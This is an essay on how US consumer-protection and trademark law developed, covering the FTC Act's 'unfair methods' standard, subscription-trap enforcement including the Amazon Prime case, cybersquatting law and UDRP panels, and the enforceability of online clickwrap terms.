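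The fear of a flood of lawsuits had little basis in this case. If American Washboard was the only maker of genuine aluminium boards, only it lost a sale when a buyer who wanted one got zinc. In 1925 another federal appeals court let the alleged sole maker of a type of safe sue on this reasoning, but the Supreme Court reversed in 1927 because the complaint did not show that the plaintiff was the only maker. Courts could have closed part of the gap by distinguishing Day's decision, but they had made little progress in 27 years. Congress gave competitors a broader federal claim in the trademark statute of 1946.

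### Why Congress did not write a list

The drafters of the 1914 Act worried mainly about monopolies and about business methods that the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 did not reach. They considered listing the forbidden practices but decided against it, for reasons reproduced in the footnotes to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Federal Trade Commission v. R. F. Keppel & Bro., Inc.* (1934). The Senate committee accepted an argument from a spokesman for Illinois manufacturers that no list could ever be complete, because if Congress banned twenty practices, businesses could come up with new ones. The House negotiators agreed that there was "no limit to human inventiveness in this field". They added that a practice might be harmful in one trade and beneficial in another.

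The first Senate bill prohibited "unfair competition". During the debate, Senator Hollis suggested "unfair methods of competition" instead, because courts might limit the shorter phrase to its common-law meaning. Congress adopted the change, deliberately avoiding the doctrine that had defeated American Washboard.

The result was a broad-standard statute, whose general words get their meaning case by case. Unlike in an ordinary lawsuit, the FTC can start a case without waiting for a victim. It issues a complaint, holds a hearing and, if it finds a violation, orders the company to stop. The company can appeal to a federal court, which must accept the agency's factual findings if evidence supports them but makes the final decision on what "unfair" means.

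Congress attached weak remedies to these broad words. *Draft for an FTC Policy Statement* (Averitt, 2024) describes the limits as compensation for the agency's wide discretion. Senator Newlands, the bill's main sponsor, defended the absence of "extreme penalties" by arguing that rights and duties under the Act would keep evolving. Weak remedies made retroactive rules less harsh, because the first company to lose under a new interpretation of "unfair" usually only had to stop the practice. But its customers got nothing back and could not sue under the Act themselves.

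How much power Congress meant to give the FTC is still disputed. In *Unfair Methods of Competition under Section 5*, Werden argues from the same historical record that the agency's powers over competition are modest and narrowly targeted. He writes that Congress knew the Constitution would not let it give a commission unlimited power to make policy. The reports quoted in *Keppel* show that Congress wanted the Act to be able to reach new practices, but they do not settle how closely a practice had to be connected to monopoly to count as an unfair method of competition.

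### Obesity cures, penny candy and trading stamps

Judges first read the words narrowly. In 1920 the Supreme Court limited them to practices already considered immoral or dangerous to competition. Even so, the Act soon covered what Day had thought beyond a court's power. The Winsted Hosiery Company had labelled underwear made largely of cotton as "natural wool". In 1922, eight years after Congress passed the Act, the Supreme Court upheld the FTC's order against the company, reasoning that false labels drew trade away from makers who labelled their goods truthfully.

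The FTC could not, however, stop a false advertisement that hurt only consumers. The Raladam Company advertised an "obesity cure" as safe, although it contained dried thyroid, which many people could not take safely without a doctor's supervision. The U.S. Supreme Court set aside the FTC's order in 1931. It accepted that the advertisements were dangerously misleading and that stopping them would serve the public. But the Act prohibited unfair methods of *competition*, and the FTC had not shown that Raladam's advertisements took business from any competitor. Doctors did not count as competitors, because they prescribed remedies and did not sell them. The Court said that Congress would have to grant the agency any broader powers.

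Three years later the Court read the Act more broadly in *Keppel*. The company sold "break and take" assortments of penny candy to shops, many of them near schools. In one assortment of 120 pieces, four had a cent hidden in the wrapper, so a child who happened to pick one got the candy free. In another, pieces cost one, two or three cents, and the child learned the price only after unwrapping the candy. The pieces were smaller or of lower quality than ordinary penny candy. At least forty manufacturers sold candy this way, while others refused because they thought it taught children to gamble.

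Keppel argued that its lottery deceived nobody and that its rivals were free to copy it. The Court accepted both points but still upheld the FTC, because the lottery exploited children who could not protect themselves and forced scrupulous manufacturers to choose between their principles and their sales. Justice Stone wrote that Congress had not confined the Act to "fixed and unyielding categories", and that the agency and the courts must consider new practices as they arise. He also denied that the FTC could ban every unethical practice. He reasoned like a common-law judge, comparing the lottery with Winsted's false labels and finding no material difference.

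After the Raladam case, the FTC had to find an injured competitor before it could act against deception. Congress took seven years to remove that requirement, but the Wheeler-Lea amendment of 1938 removed it for every trade at once by adding a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices".

In 1972 the U.S. Supreme Court read the amended words broadly. Sperry & Hutchinson sold trading stamps to shops, which gave them to customers to collect and exchange for gifts. The company used lawsuits and threats to suppress businesses that bought, sold or swapped its stamps. The FTC ordered it to stop, but an appeals court held that the agency could ban only conduct that violated the letter or spirit of antitrust law. The Supreme Court rejected that limit and held that the FTC could act against practices that harmed consumers, whether or not they also harmed competition.

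The Court still did not uphold the FTC's order. The FTC's lawyers defended the order as consumer protection, but the agency's own decision had relied on harm to competition, and a court may not uphold an agency's order for reasons the agency did not give. The FTC therefore had to explain how it applied the statute, even though the statute's words were broad.

### The present test for deception

A footnote in the 1972 judgment quoted three factors that the FTC had used since 1964 to identify unfairness: offence to public policy, immoral or oppressive conduct, and substantial injury. The agency later drew on its past decisions to write two more precise tests, one for deception and one for unfairness.

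The FTC (1983) sent Congress its policy statement on deception over the dissent of two commissioners. The policy has three requirements for deception, the first of which is a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead. The agency looks at the whole advertisement or transaction, so accurate fine print may not make up for a false headline. It does not have to prove that anyone was deceived.

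Under the second element, the FTC judges a claim from the viewpoint of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. A baker may sell "Danish pastry" made in America, even if a few people think it comes from Denmark. If a seller aims at a particular group, the FTC asks how an ordinary member of that group would react, so it judges a cancer cure from the viewpoint of terminally ill people. Exaggeration that nobody takes seriously is lawful, but the FTC rejected this defence from a seller who called a television antenna an "electronic miracle".

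The third element is materiality, meaning that the deception is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims about cost or safety are material. The false word on Saginaw's zinc washboards would easily meet this test, since the company stamped it there to attract buyers.

### The present test for unfairness

Some practices harm people without misleading them. One furnace company's salesmen dismantled furnaces for inspection and refused to reassemble them until the owner agreed to buy parts or services. In a letter to two senators, the FTC (1980) used this as an example of unfairness and explained that consumer injury had become the most important of the three factors. The agency said that it had never treated a practice as unfair solely for being immoral and would not do so in future, because truly unethical conduct almost always injured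 consumers or violated public policy anyway.

Congress wrote most of this approach into the Act in 1994. Under the present text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 45*, the FTC may call a practice unfair only if it meets three conditions:

- It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers. The 1980 letter had explained that a small harm to many people can be substantial, while hurt feelings ordinarily are not.
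- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury. The furnace owners could not, once their heating lay in pieces on the floor.
- Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The 1980 letter gives the example of a seller who leaves out complex technical data, which makes comparison harder but may keep the price down.

The 1980 letter had allowed a clear public policy to establish unfairness on its own in some cases, but in 1994 Congress limited public policy to supporting evidence. So the meaning of "unfair" developed through cases for eighty years, and then Congress kept most of the result and cut back the rest. Courts still have to interpret the 1994 wording, and *Misinterpreting Section 5(n) of the FTC Act* (2024) criticises how one court applied it to Kochava, a company that sells location data from mobile phones.

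### Can settlements serve as precedents?

The development from *Keppel* to the 1994 test depended on agency decisions and judgments that gave reasons. Such judgments are rare in the FTC's privacy work. *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (Solove and Hartzog, 2014) counted more than 170 privacy complaints since the late 1990s, only one of which had produced a judicial opinion. Companies settled nearly all the others. The paper argues that these settlements still work like a body of common law and regulate privacy more broadly than almost any statute or tort.

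Their evidence is that company lawyers study each new settlement the way investors study the words of the Federal Reserve chairman. The agency also built on its earlier cases. It first held companies to the promises in their privacy policies, then moved to conduct that broke no promise. For example, it brought a complaint against Frostwire, a maker of file-sharing software, over default settings that made users' files public without their realising it. The settlement required Frostwire to issue a corrective patch and restricted such defaults in future.

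Solove and Hartzog also explain why companies settle. A first violation usually carries no fine, so a company saves little by fighting. It can settle without admitting wrongdoing, although its obligations may last for twenty years. In 2014 courts also deferred to the agency's interpretation of the law, but this reason has weakened since the Supreme Court ended the general doctrine of deference in 2024. The FTC also picks cases it expects to win. David Vladeck, a former head of its consumer protection bureau, told them that staff "wouldn't bring a close case" to the commissioners.

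That last reason weakens the comparison with common law, because close cases show where a boundary lies. A lawyer who reads fifty settlements of clear violations learns what the FTC will certainly attack, but little about what a court would permit. *Defining Section 5 of the FTC Act* makes a related objection, that settlements do not separate lawful from unlawful conduct and the FTC generally doesn't treat them as binding, and it recommends formal guidelines. The International Center for Law & Economics' *FTC Process and the Misguided Notion of an FTC "Common Law" of Data Security* adds that the FTC's process differs so much from a trial that it probably produces different rules.

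A further objection is that the Act gives settlements less effect on other companies than contested orders. If the FTC wins a contested case, it can seek penalties from other companies that later engage in the same practice with actual knowledge that it is unlawful. A contested order can therefore affect companies that were not part of the case, as a precedent does. Congress excluded settlements from this provision in 1994, so a settlement binds only the company that signed it.

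### Three companies that fought

Solove and Hartzog noted that two data-security cases were still undecided. Both later reached appeals courts, and the results support only part of their thesis.

Hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and obtained payment details of more than 619,000 customers. The FTC sued Wyndham in 2012, alleging that it had stored card numbers in readable text and used easily guessed passwords. Wyndham argued that "unfair" did not cover poor security and that businesses lacked fair notice because the agency had never explained what security the law required.

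In August 2015 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia, ruled for the FTC. It held that Wyndham was entitled to notice of what the statute meant, and that a company could foresee a court weighing the likely harm to customers against the cost of better protection. Wyndham had particular reason to expect this because it had been hacked three times. The judges thought the complaints the FTC had published alongside its settlements with other companies could have helped Wyndham see the risk. But they agreed that the settlement orders themselves were of little use, because the orders contained no admission of liability and concerned future conduct.

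A case against LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory, tested how specific an FTC order must be. An employee had installed a music-sharing program on a work computer, which exposed a file containing data on about 9,300 patients. The FTC issued its complaint in 2013 and eventually ordered the laboratory to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme. Many companies had accepted similar wording in settlements. In June 2018 the Eleventh Circuit, in Atlanta, assumed that LabMD's conduct was unfair but held the order unenforceable. The order did not tell the company what to do or stop doing, so a judge asked to punish a violation would have had no standard to apply. The FTC then began writing more detailed security orders.

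Solove and Hartzog had written that the agency's standards were becoming so specific that they resembled rules. But LabMD's case, which it won after it had stopped operating, shows that one of the agency's most common requirements was not specific enough. Nobody had found this out while companies kept signing consent orders.

In the third case, AMG Capital, the FTC lost one way of getting refunds for consumers. The Act lets the FTC ask a court for a "permanent injunction", and from the 1980s courts read those words to include refunds. Solove and Hartzog quote an FTC summary saying that courts had "uniformly accepted" this reading. The FTC relied on it to win a $1.27 billion order against Scott Tucker, whose companies misled borrowers about the cost of payday loans. In April 2021 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that order. Justice Breyer reasoned that an injunction controls future conduct,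 and that Congress had provided for refunds elsewhere in the Act, with conditions that the FTC had bypassed.

Judges had built this remedy case by case, much as they build a common-law rule, and businesses and the agency had relied on it for decades. But the remedy depended on the wording of a statute, and the Supreme Court ended it based on that wording. The FTC can now usually obtain refunds only if a company has broken a specific rule or statute, or by the slower route of issuing an order and then suing over dishonest or fraudulent conduct.

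### The states' versions

State statutes often let private plaintiffs sue for damages, which the federal Act does not. Many copy the federal wording and are known as "little FTC Acts". Milner, in *From Rancid to Reasonable* (2024), counts about two dozen that let private plaintiffs sue over unfair methods of competition, in addition to the better-known state laws on consumer deception.

States have interpreted the same words differently. Milner finds tests of unfairness that range from a ban on "rancid" behaviour to the careful balancing of antitrust law, and most states have not taken account of the FTC's changing guidance. Milner also cites Butler and Wright, who concluded that the FTC would not have condemned the conduct in about 40 per cent of successful state consumer claims. Epic, a games company, won a nationwide injunction against Apple under California's statute, although the court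 found no violation of antitrust law. Taxi companies have used such statutes against Uber to enforce local rules that protected their own monopolies. A general standard can therefore help established businesses resist a new technology as well as help customers deceived by one.

### A subscription that is hard to leave

Subscription traps show how these instruments work on a single practice. In what lawyers call a negative option, a seller treats a customer's silence as permission to keep charging. In 1973 the FTC made a rule for book and record clubs that announced each month's selection and sent it unless the member refused. The rule covered only that arrangement, so it did not apply to the free trials and automatic renewals that later spread online.

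The Act's general words covered subscription traps. A hidden monthly charge is deceptive if a reasonable customer would miss it, since price is plainly material. A cancellation process that wears people down can be unfair, because the total loss is large even if each customer loses little, and a confusing series of screens rarely benefits anyone. It is harder to decide whether customers could reasonably have avoided the loss, because persistent ones do manage to cancel.

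Congress added a narrower statute, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), in December 2010. A Senate committee had investigated companies that offered shoppers a discount at the end of an online purchase and enrolled them in paid membership clubs, using card details the first shop had passed on. ROSCA restricted that transfer. It also required sellers using any online negative option to clearly disclose the material terms before taking billing information, obtain the customer's express informed consent before charging, and provide "simple mechanisms" to stop the charges.

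ROSCA applies to internet sales without specifying a screen design, and it combines a specific duty with a general word, "simple", that it does not define. It also treats a violation as a breach of an FTC rule, so the FTC can seek penalties and refunds. That made little difference while courts were granting refunds under the FTC Act itself, but after 2021 it made ROSCA one of the agency's most valuable tools.

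### The click-to-cancel rule

The FTC also tried to replace its 1973 rule. It asked for comments in October 2019, published a proposal in March 2023 and received more than 16,000 responses. The final "click-to-cancel" rule of October 2024 required sellers to make cancelling at least as easy as signing up, for telephone and in-person sales as well as those on websites.

Industry groups challenged the rule, and on 8 July 2025 the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the Midwest, struck down all of it, six days before the main provisions would have taken effect. The judges objected to the FTC's procedure and did not find the requirements themselves unreasonable. If a rule will affect the economy by more than $100 million a year, the agency must publish a preliminary analysis of costs, benefits and alternatives along with the proposal. The FTC published none because it had estimated a smaller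 effect. An administrative judge later found that the effect would exceed the threshold, but the agency went ahead with only a final analysis.

This requirement came from a political fight over the FTC's ambitions. Congress gave the agency general power to make consumer protection rules in 1975, but added procedural safeguards in 1980 after what Szoka (2014) calls a "dramatic stand-off", and the FTC largely abandoned such rulemaking. The agency can thus apply the statute's broad words in individual cases, but must use a slow, fragile procedure to turn them into general rules. In early 2026 the FTC began again, issuing a new advance notice to ask the public whether and how to regulate negative options.

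### Amazon and Genesis Tech

While the rule was failing, the FTC pursued Amazon under ROSCA and the FTC Act. Its June 2023 complaint alleged that Amazon had enrolled millions of people in Prime, its paid membership programme, without their informed consent. To cancel, a customer had to go through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options, a process that Amazon's staff called "Iliad", after Homer's epic about the long Trojan War. Amazon simplified the process shortly before the agency sued.

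On 17 September 2025 the trial judge ruled that Amazon had violated ROSCA by collecting billing information before disclosing Prime's terms. He left other questions, including whether cancelling was "simple", for a jury. Amazon settled on 25 September, days into the trial, without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds to an estimated 35 million customers. Some of them would automatically receive up to $51 each.

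The settlement also required a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel. Amazon may no longer label the button "No, I don't want Free Shipping", but no court has decided whether another company may use such a label. Dickinson had treated a similar line about not liking to save money as irritating but probably harmless.

In June 2026 the FTC sued Genesis Tech, related companies and eight individuals over a group of products that included the fitness app MadMuscles and the document service PDF Guru. The FTC alleges, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Widens Subscription Crackdown With Sweeping Complaint Against Genesis Tech* (2026), that a quiz or cheap trial drew customers in, the renewal terms were hard to find, cancelling was difficult, and a $1.99 charge could turn into $45 a month. A federal court issued a temporary order halting the operation. The allegations have not been proved,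 but the agency did not need a new rule to challenge a pattern spread across many apps.

The *Wiley Consumer Protection Download* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, records further cases that August. The FTC used ROSCA and other statutes against a credit repair business on 3 August and obtained a temporary order and an asset freeze the next day. A bill payment company and its founders settled a 2024 complaint for $2.1 million. Colorado's attorney general settled with a car wash chain over automatic renewals, which shows that the practice extends beyond the internet.

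New York City has also acted against subscription traps, through an executive order that Mayor Zohran Mamdani signed in January 2026. The city's consumer protection law prohibits deceptive trade practices in general terms and lets the city's consumer department define them by rule. The city can therefore write detailed requirements without waiting for Congress or a new local statute, though only for business done with its own consumers.

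| Instrument | Start | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSCA | Senate investigation, 2009 | Statute, December 2010 | Under two years |
| Click-to-cancel rule | First call for comments, October 2019 | Final rule, October 2024; struck down, July 2025 | Five years to write, nine months to lose |
| Amazon case | Complaint, June 2023 | Settlement, September 2025 | Two years and three months |
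| Genesis Tech case | Complaint, June 2026 | Temporary order, June 2026 | Less than a month |
| Credit repair case | Complaint, 3 August 2026 | Temporary order, 4 August 2026 | One day |

A court order was the fastest way to stop one business, and Congress was the fastest at making a rule for all online sellers. The agency's rulemaking was slower than either. But the figures make Congress look faster than it was, because they start when senators began to investigate, and companies had already been using the membership-club scheme for years. They also make the courts look faster, because the temporary orders only preserve the existing situation until a judge can decide who is right.

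Congress passed ROSCA quickly, but the statute did not soon produce a settled rule. It was almost fifteen years old when the judge ruled against Amazon, and the settlement ended the case before the jury could decide whether six clicks were "simple".

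## Domain-name squatting: an English judgment and an American statute

In the mid-1990s anyone could register a web address ending in .com for $100. Network Solutions, which ran the register, gave each name to the first applicant without checking whether the applicant had any right to it. Some people registered the names of well-known companies and either offered to sell them to those companies or kept them, a practice that became known as cybersquatting. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *The Anticybersquatting Consumer Protection Act* (1999) describes a small Canadian company that held umbro.com and asked the soccer brand Umbro for $50,000 for the company's only shareholder, $50,000 for a charity and free soccer equipment for life.

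Companies first used existing law against domain-name squatters. Appeal courts ruled against squatters in California in April 1998 and in London that July. Congress passed a statute on the subject in November 1999.

### One in a Million: a name as an instrument of fraud

In the England and Wales Court of Appeal's *British Telecommunications Plc & Ors v One In A Million Ltd* (1998), Lord Justice Aldous described how two dealers, Conway and Nicholson, had registered marksandspencer.com, sainsbury.com, virgin.org, bt.org and other famous names. In September 1996 Conway offered burgerking.co.uk to Burger King for £25,000 plus VAT, and said he would otherwise offer it to anyone else who was interested. That November, after BT threatened to sue, he gave up two names and promised not to register any more like them. Four months later Nicholson registered britishtelecom.com, and one of the dealers'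 websites then listed BT as a client.

BT, Marks & Spencer, Sainsbury's, Virgin and Ladbrokes sued the dealers for trade mark infringement and for passing off, or presenting one's business as another's. The dealers replied that they had passed nothing off because they had never used the names. They argued that keeping a name from its owner deceived nobody and that most of the names had honest uses. Some people are called Sainsbury or have the initials BT, and unrelated companies are called Virgin. If a buyer did use a name to deceive, the dealers said, they would not be liable merely for helping him.

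The trial judge, Jonathan Sumption, accepted part of this in November 1997. He held that registering a deceptive name is not in itself passing off, since there is "no such tort as going equipped for passing-off". But a court can forbid a wrong that someone threatens to commit, and he found a threat here. Marks & Spencer would pay for marksandspencer.com only because the name was dangerous in a stranger's hands. Without a full trial, he ordered the dealers to stop.

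The Court of Appeal upheld his order, but Aldous went further and held that registration could itself be passing off. Anyone who looked up marksandspencer.co.uk in the public register would learn that it belonged to One In A Million Limited. He thought many of them would wrongly conclude that the company was connected with Marks & Spencer.

He also held that the names were "instruments of fraud", an idea he took from much older cases. In 1855 a judge had stopped a business from selling copies of an eau de Cologne maker's labels. The shopkeepers who bought the labels knew they were copies, but could use them to deceive customers. In 1901 a court ordered a company to change its name because its founders had copied the name of a French car maker, Panhard et Levassor, to keep that firm out of England. In 1996 another judge ruled against people who had registered a company called Glaxowellcome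 before the two drug firms merged, and wanted £100,000 for the name.

Aldous derived a general test from these cases. A court should look at the similarity of the names, the defendant's intention, the type of trade and the other circumstances. It can grant an injunction if someone produced the name to enable passing off, and the name is suited to that and likely to be used fraudulently. The possibility of an honest buyer for virgin.org did not help the dealers, because they had chosen the name for Virgin's reputation.

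In 1980, Lord Diplock had listed five requirements for passing off, including a misrepresentation to customers. Aldous declined to treat the list as fixed in every detail, because that would stop the common law "evolving to meet changes in methods of trade and communication".

### What is strained in the reasoning

Sumption's remark about going equipped is the obvious objection to the wider ruling. Few shoppers consulted the register, and those who did might have taken the unfamiliar company name as a sign that Marks & Spencer did not own the address. The only people certain to have dealt with Conway and Nicholson were the companies themselves, and they knew what was going on.

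The comparison with the labels is also loose. The only natural use of a copied label is to go on a bottle and mislead the buyer, whereas a web address such as virgin.org has several natural uses, so Aldous had to rely on the dealers' intentions to classify it as an instrument of fraud. He himself said their purpose was to extract money from the companies, which sounds more like extortion than deception.

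The doctrine has limits. SCL's *There's Still Only One in a Million*, a commentary published by a British society for computer lawyers, describes a later claim in which the claimants conceded that using the disputed name would not inherently deceive anyone. They sought its transfer because of how the defendants were using it. According to the commentary, such an order was never going to be easy to get.

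### Panavision: a statute stretched by judges

The American squatter was Dennis Toeppen of Illinois, who had registered more than 100 companies' marks as domain names. In December 1995 Panavision, which makes film cameras, found that he was using panavision.com to show photographs of the town of Pana, Illinois. He asked for $13,000 for the name. When Panavision refused, he registered panaflex.com, which matched the company's other trademark, and put up a page with the word "Hello".

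Panavision sued under the Federal Trademark Dilution Act of 1995. The Act bars others from using a famous mark commercially in a way that weakens its power to identify the owner's goods, even if nobody is confused. Toeppen replied that an address is not a commercial use, and earlier decisions had held that registration alone was not enough. But in *Panavision International, L.P. v. Toeppen* (1998), the Ninth Circuit held that his business was selling trademarks to their owners, so his attempted sale was a commercial use.

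Dilution was harder to establish. Courts recognised two kinds: blurring, when another seller puts the mark on its own goods, and tarnishment, when someone links it to something shoddy or offensive. Toeppen had done neither, but the court held that dilution was not limited to these two kinds. It held that he had weakened the mark because customers who failed to find Panavision at the obvious address might give up looking.

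Schwimmer Legal's *Panavision Int'l, L.P. v. Toeppen* calls the ruling a stop-gap and reports an objection from the trademark scholar Thomas McCarthy. He argued that dilution law deals with uses that weaken a mark, not with keeping the mark's owner off the internet or extorting money from the owner. Aldous faced much the same difficulty with deception. The American judges did have some support from Congress, since Senator Leahy had said in 1995 that he hoped the dilution statute would help against deceptive internet addresses.

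The statute's wording still limited judges, because it protected only famous marks, and only against commercial use. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit rejected a dilution claim by the office-supplies company Avery Dennison on both points. The judges remarked that they were the third panel in just over a year to apply "centuries-old trademark law" to the internet.

### The 1999 Act

The Senate Judiciary Committee found that many squatters no longer offered names for sale, because an offer had made Toeppen liable. Instead, they registered hundreds of names and waited for the owners to approach them. Some courts had declined to help the owners, and many owners paid because suing cost more. Squatters had learned from each ruling what to avoid. Dickinson praises judges' flexibility without mentioning this drawback of narrow holdings.

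Congress moved fast. Senators introduced the Anticybersquatting Consumer Protection Act on 21 June 1999, and it became law on 29 November. It makes a person liable for registering, trafficking in or using a domain name that is identical or confusingly similar to someone else's distinctive mark, with a bad-faith intent to profit from the mark. The mark need not be famous, and, as the Fifth Circuit's *TMI, Inc. v. Maxwell* (2004) points out, the Act has no specific requirement of commercial use. To decide whether there was bad faith, a court may consider nine factors:

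1. whether the holder has a trademark or similar right in the name
2. whether it is the holder's own name, or one people commonly use for the holder
3. whether the holder has used it for a genuine business
4. whether the site makes genuine noncommercial or fair use of the mark, for instance in criticism
5. whether the holder meant to divert the owner's customers by confusing them
6. whether the holder offered to sell the name without having used it, or meaning to use it, for a genuine business
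7. whether the holder gave false contact details
8. whether the holder collected many names that copy other people's marks
9. how distinctive and famous the mark is

The sixth factor follows *Panavision*, and the eighth covers squatters who had learned from that case not to offer their names for sale. No factor is decisive and courts may consider others, so judges still weigh each case much as they would under a common-law test. The committee wanted to protect people like the parents who had registered pokey.org for their young son, nicknamed Pokey. A court cannot find bad faith if the holder reasonably believed the use was lawful.

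Ramirez (2002) complained that the Act "merely codifies existing cybersquatting case law" and hardly addresses the difficult case, where both parties have a valid claim to a name. This criticism is fair for some of the factors but not for the remedies, because the Act allows an owner who cannot prove a loss to choose damages that the court sets at between $1,000 and $100,000 for each name.

The Act also lets a trademark owner sue the domain name itself. Many squatters registered under aliases, which left nobody to serve with court papers. If the owner cannot find the holder after a diligent search, a court can cancel or transfer the name, but it cannot award damages. The committee thought this would also protect dissidents who had hidden their identity for good reasons, since trademark owners would have less need to track them down. The power extends to known holders who are beyond an American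 court's reach. Harrods of London used it to sue 60 domain names that a separate Harrods company in Buenos Aires had registered in Virginia. Courts have long heard cases against ships and other property, but owners needed legislation to sue a domain name this way.

The Act applied to names registered before it passed, although the fixed damages did not cover earlier conduct. In *Sporty's Farm L.L.C. v. Sportsman's Market, Inc.* (2000), Judge Guido Calabresi applied the Act to a dispute that had begun under the dilution statute and was already on appeal when the Act passed. Calabresi had once proposed letting courts update old statutes, but in this case Congress changed the law before he ruled.

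### Misspelled names

Squatters then began registering likely misspellings of existing domain names. In November 1999 John Zuccarini registered joecarton.com and four other variations on joecartoon.com, the site of a cartoonist named Joseph Shields. Visitors who mistyped the address could not leave without clicking through a series of advertisements, and Zuccarini earned 10 to 25 cents a click. At three in the morning, hours after receiving Shields's lawsuit, he turned the sites into protests against cruelty to animals in the cartoons.

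Older trademark law might not have stopped a typosquatter. In 1996 an appeals court had let a company use the telephone number that callers most often dialled by mistake when trying to reach Holiday Inn. The *Panavision* judges distinguished that case because the company had never used the hotel's trademark, and a typosquatter could have argued that he hadn't used anyone's trademark either.

In *Shields v. Zuccarini* (2001), Zuccarini argued that the new Act covered only people who registered a famous name to sell it or block its owner. The Third Circuit held that "confusingly similar" includes deliberate misspellings. It also cited the Senate committee's account of a child who typed "dosney.com" and reached a pornographic site. Congress had therefore anticipated such misspellings and used wording broad enough to cover them.

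Shields won an injunction within four months of the registrations, and later $50,000 in damages and about $39,000 in legal fees. But Zuccarini had testified that his roughly 3,000 sites earned at least $800,000 a year, and he registered another 1,644 misspelled names during the case. Out-Law reported that a court in a separate case ordered him to pay $500,000, the statutory maximum for the five names involved.

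In 2006, according to Out-Law, the English Court of Appeal held that registering phone4u.co.uk, one letter short of the retailer Phones 4u, had created an instrument of fraud. The principle from 1998 covered the case without any new law. But the ruling came seven years after the name was registered, and the trial judge had applied the wrong tests.

The English courts and Congress both responded quickly to the original practice. The courts ruled on appeal less than two years after Conway's letter to Burger King. Congress acted four years after Toeppen's demand to Panavision, and by then American judges had already given some owners a remedy. The two rules differ in remedies and scope. The Act offers fixed damages and a way to reach absent squatters, but it applies only to addresses that a registration body assigns. The committee deliberately left out screen names, so the Act does not cover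 taking a company's name for a social media account. The English rule has no such limit, and a court has since applied it to a bad-faith trade mark application, as Stevens & Bolton's *Brand owners profit from new cause of action* describes.

### Why most disputes go to private panels

Few trademark owners now need either the English judgment or the American statute. In 1999 ICANN, the Californian body that oversees .com and similar domains, adopted the Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy (UDRP) on the advice of WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. Everyone who registers a .com name accepts the policy as part of the contract. To win, a trademark owner must show that the name is confusingly similar to its mark, that the holder has no legitimate interest in the name, and that the holder registered and used it in bad faith. Panellists decide on written arguments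 and can have the name transferred or cancelled.

A decision usually comes about two months after filing, according to GigaLaw's *Domain Name Disputes Rise and Fall in 2025*. The owner does not have to find the holder or work out which country's courts have jurisdiction, and the contract binds holders everywhere.

The panels have also built up case law. In one of the first disputes, the holder had put nothing on the site and did not reply to the complaint. The panel inferred from the nature of the mark that he was targeting its owner, and later panels developed this reasoning into a doctrine called passive holding. The doctrine covers the silent squatters who had troubled American courts. WIPO's guide to the decisions, updated in February 2026, draws on more than 1,400 of them. The system has no internal appeal, and Hogan Lovells' *Domain Name News November/December 2025* (2025) reports that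 a recent review found many procedural questions that would need settling before one could be introduced.

The five UDRP providers issued 8,476 decisions in 2025, according to GigaLaw (Domain Name Wire, *UDRP cybersquatting decisions fall in 2025*, 2026). WIPO alone received a record 6,282 cases that year, including disputes under some countries' own policies (Domain Name Wire, *WIPO handles record number of domain disputes in 2025*, 2026). GigaLaw found that the number of UDRP decisions rose by more than 11 per cent year on year in the second quarter of 2026. Britain's .uk addresses have had a separate dispute service for 25 years, and WIPO was to take over its administration under the same rules (Lambert, *WIPO to Manage ".uk" Domain Name Disputes from 7 July 2026*, 2026).

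Panels ordered the name transferred to the trademark owner in 93.3 per cent of decisions in the third quarter of 2025, according to Domain Name Wire's *UDRP decisions up 10% in Q3* (2025). But a panel cannot award damages, so a squatter who loses gives up little more than the name, and GigaLaw's *Domain Names in UDRP Cases Spike 41%* lists "few deterrents" among the reasons for the growing caseload. WIPO reports that in one 2025 case, the holder's use of a squatted name nearly diverted $800,000 to a fraudulent bank account.

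## Online consent screens and hidden terms

The panels that decide domain-name disputes get their power from a contract that every registrant accepts, and many websites bind their customers in the same way. Their terms of service, which few people read, often contain an arbitration clause, which requires the customer to take any dispute to a private arbitrator and usually bars them from joining a class action. The Federal Arbitration Act requires courts to enforce these clauses, but only against someone who agreed to them. So when a customer sues over a hidden charge and the company asks the judge to send the case to arbitration, the judge must first decide whether the customer's clicks made a contract. Judges decide this under the common law of contract, which has therefore come to regulate details such as font sizes and button labels.

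Judges sort consent screens into types, named after the "shrinkwrap" film around boxed software. The Ninth Circuit's *Chabolla v. ClassPass Inc* (2025) lists four:

- Clickwrap requires the user to tick a box or click a button to accept the terms. Courts routinely enforce it.
- Scrollwrap also makes the user scroll through the full terms first, which gives the strongest notice.
- Browsewrap is only a link somewhere on the site, to terms under which using the site counts as acceptance. Courts consistently refuse to enforce it.
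- A sign-in wrap is a page which says that signing up or continuing counts as agreeing to linked terms, without a separate box to tick.

The outcome is hardest to predict for sign-in wraps.

### From a download button to a two-part test

Congress established in 2000 that a contract could be electronic, but legislatures and courts had said little about how the consent screen should look. The first federal appeals ruling on that question came in October 2002, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Intellectual Property and Technology Practice News* (2002).

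*Specht v. Netscape Communications Corp* (2002), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, concerned a free Netscape program called SmartDownload. Users sued, saying the program secretly reported their downloads to the company, and Netscape invoked an arbitration clause in the program's licence. The "Download" button was at the bottom of the web page's first screen, and visitors would see the invitation to review and agree to the licence only if they scrolled further. Netscape knew how to obtain clearer consent, because its browser would not install until the user clicked "Yes" to a licence.

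Netscape relied on precedents about terms printed on paper. Under these, someone who takes an airport parking ticket with terms printed on it has had fair warning of them, whether or not they read them. The Second Circuit agreed that the same principles apply to screens, but found this case different because nothing in front of these users mentioned a licence. It applied an older California rule that people are not bound by inconspicuous terms in a document that does not look like a contract. A body that drafts model state laws had written a code for software licences, but only Maryland and Virginia had adopted it.

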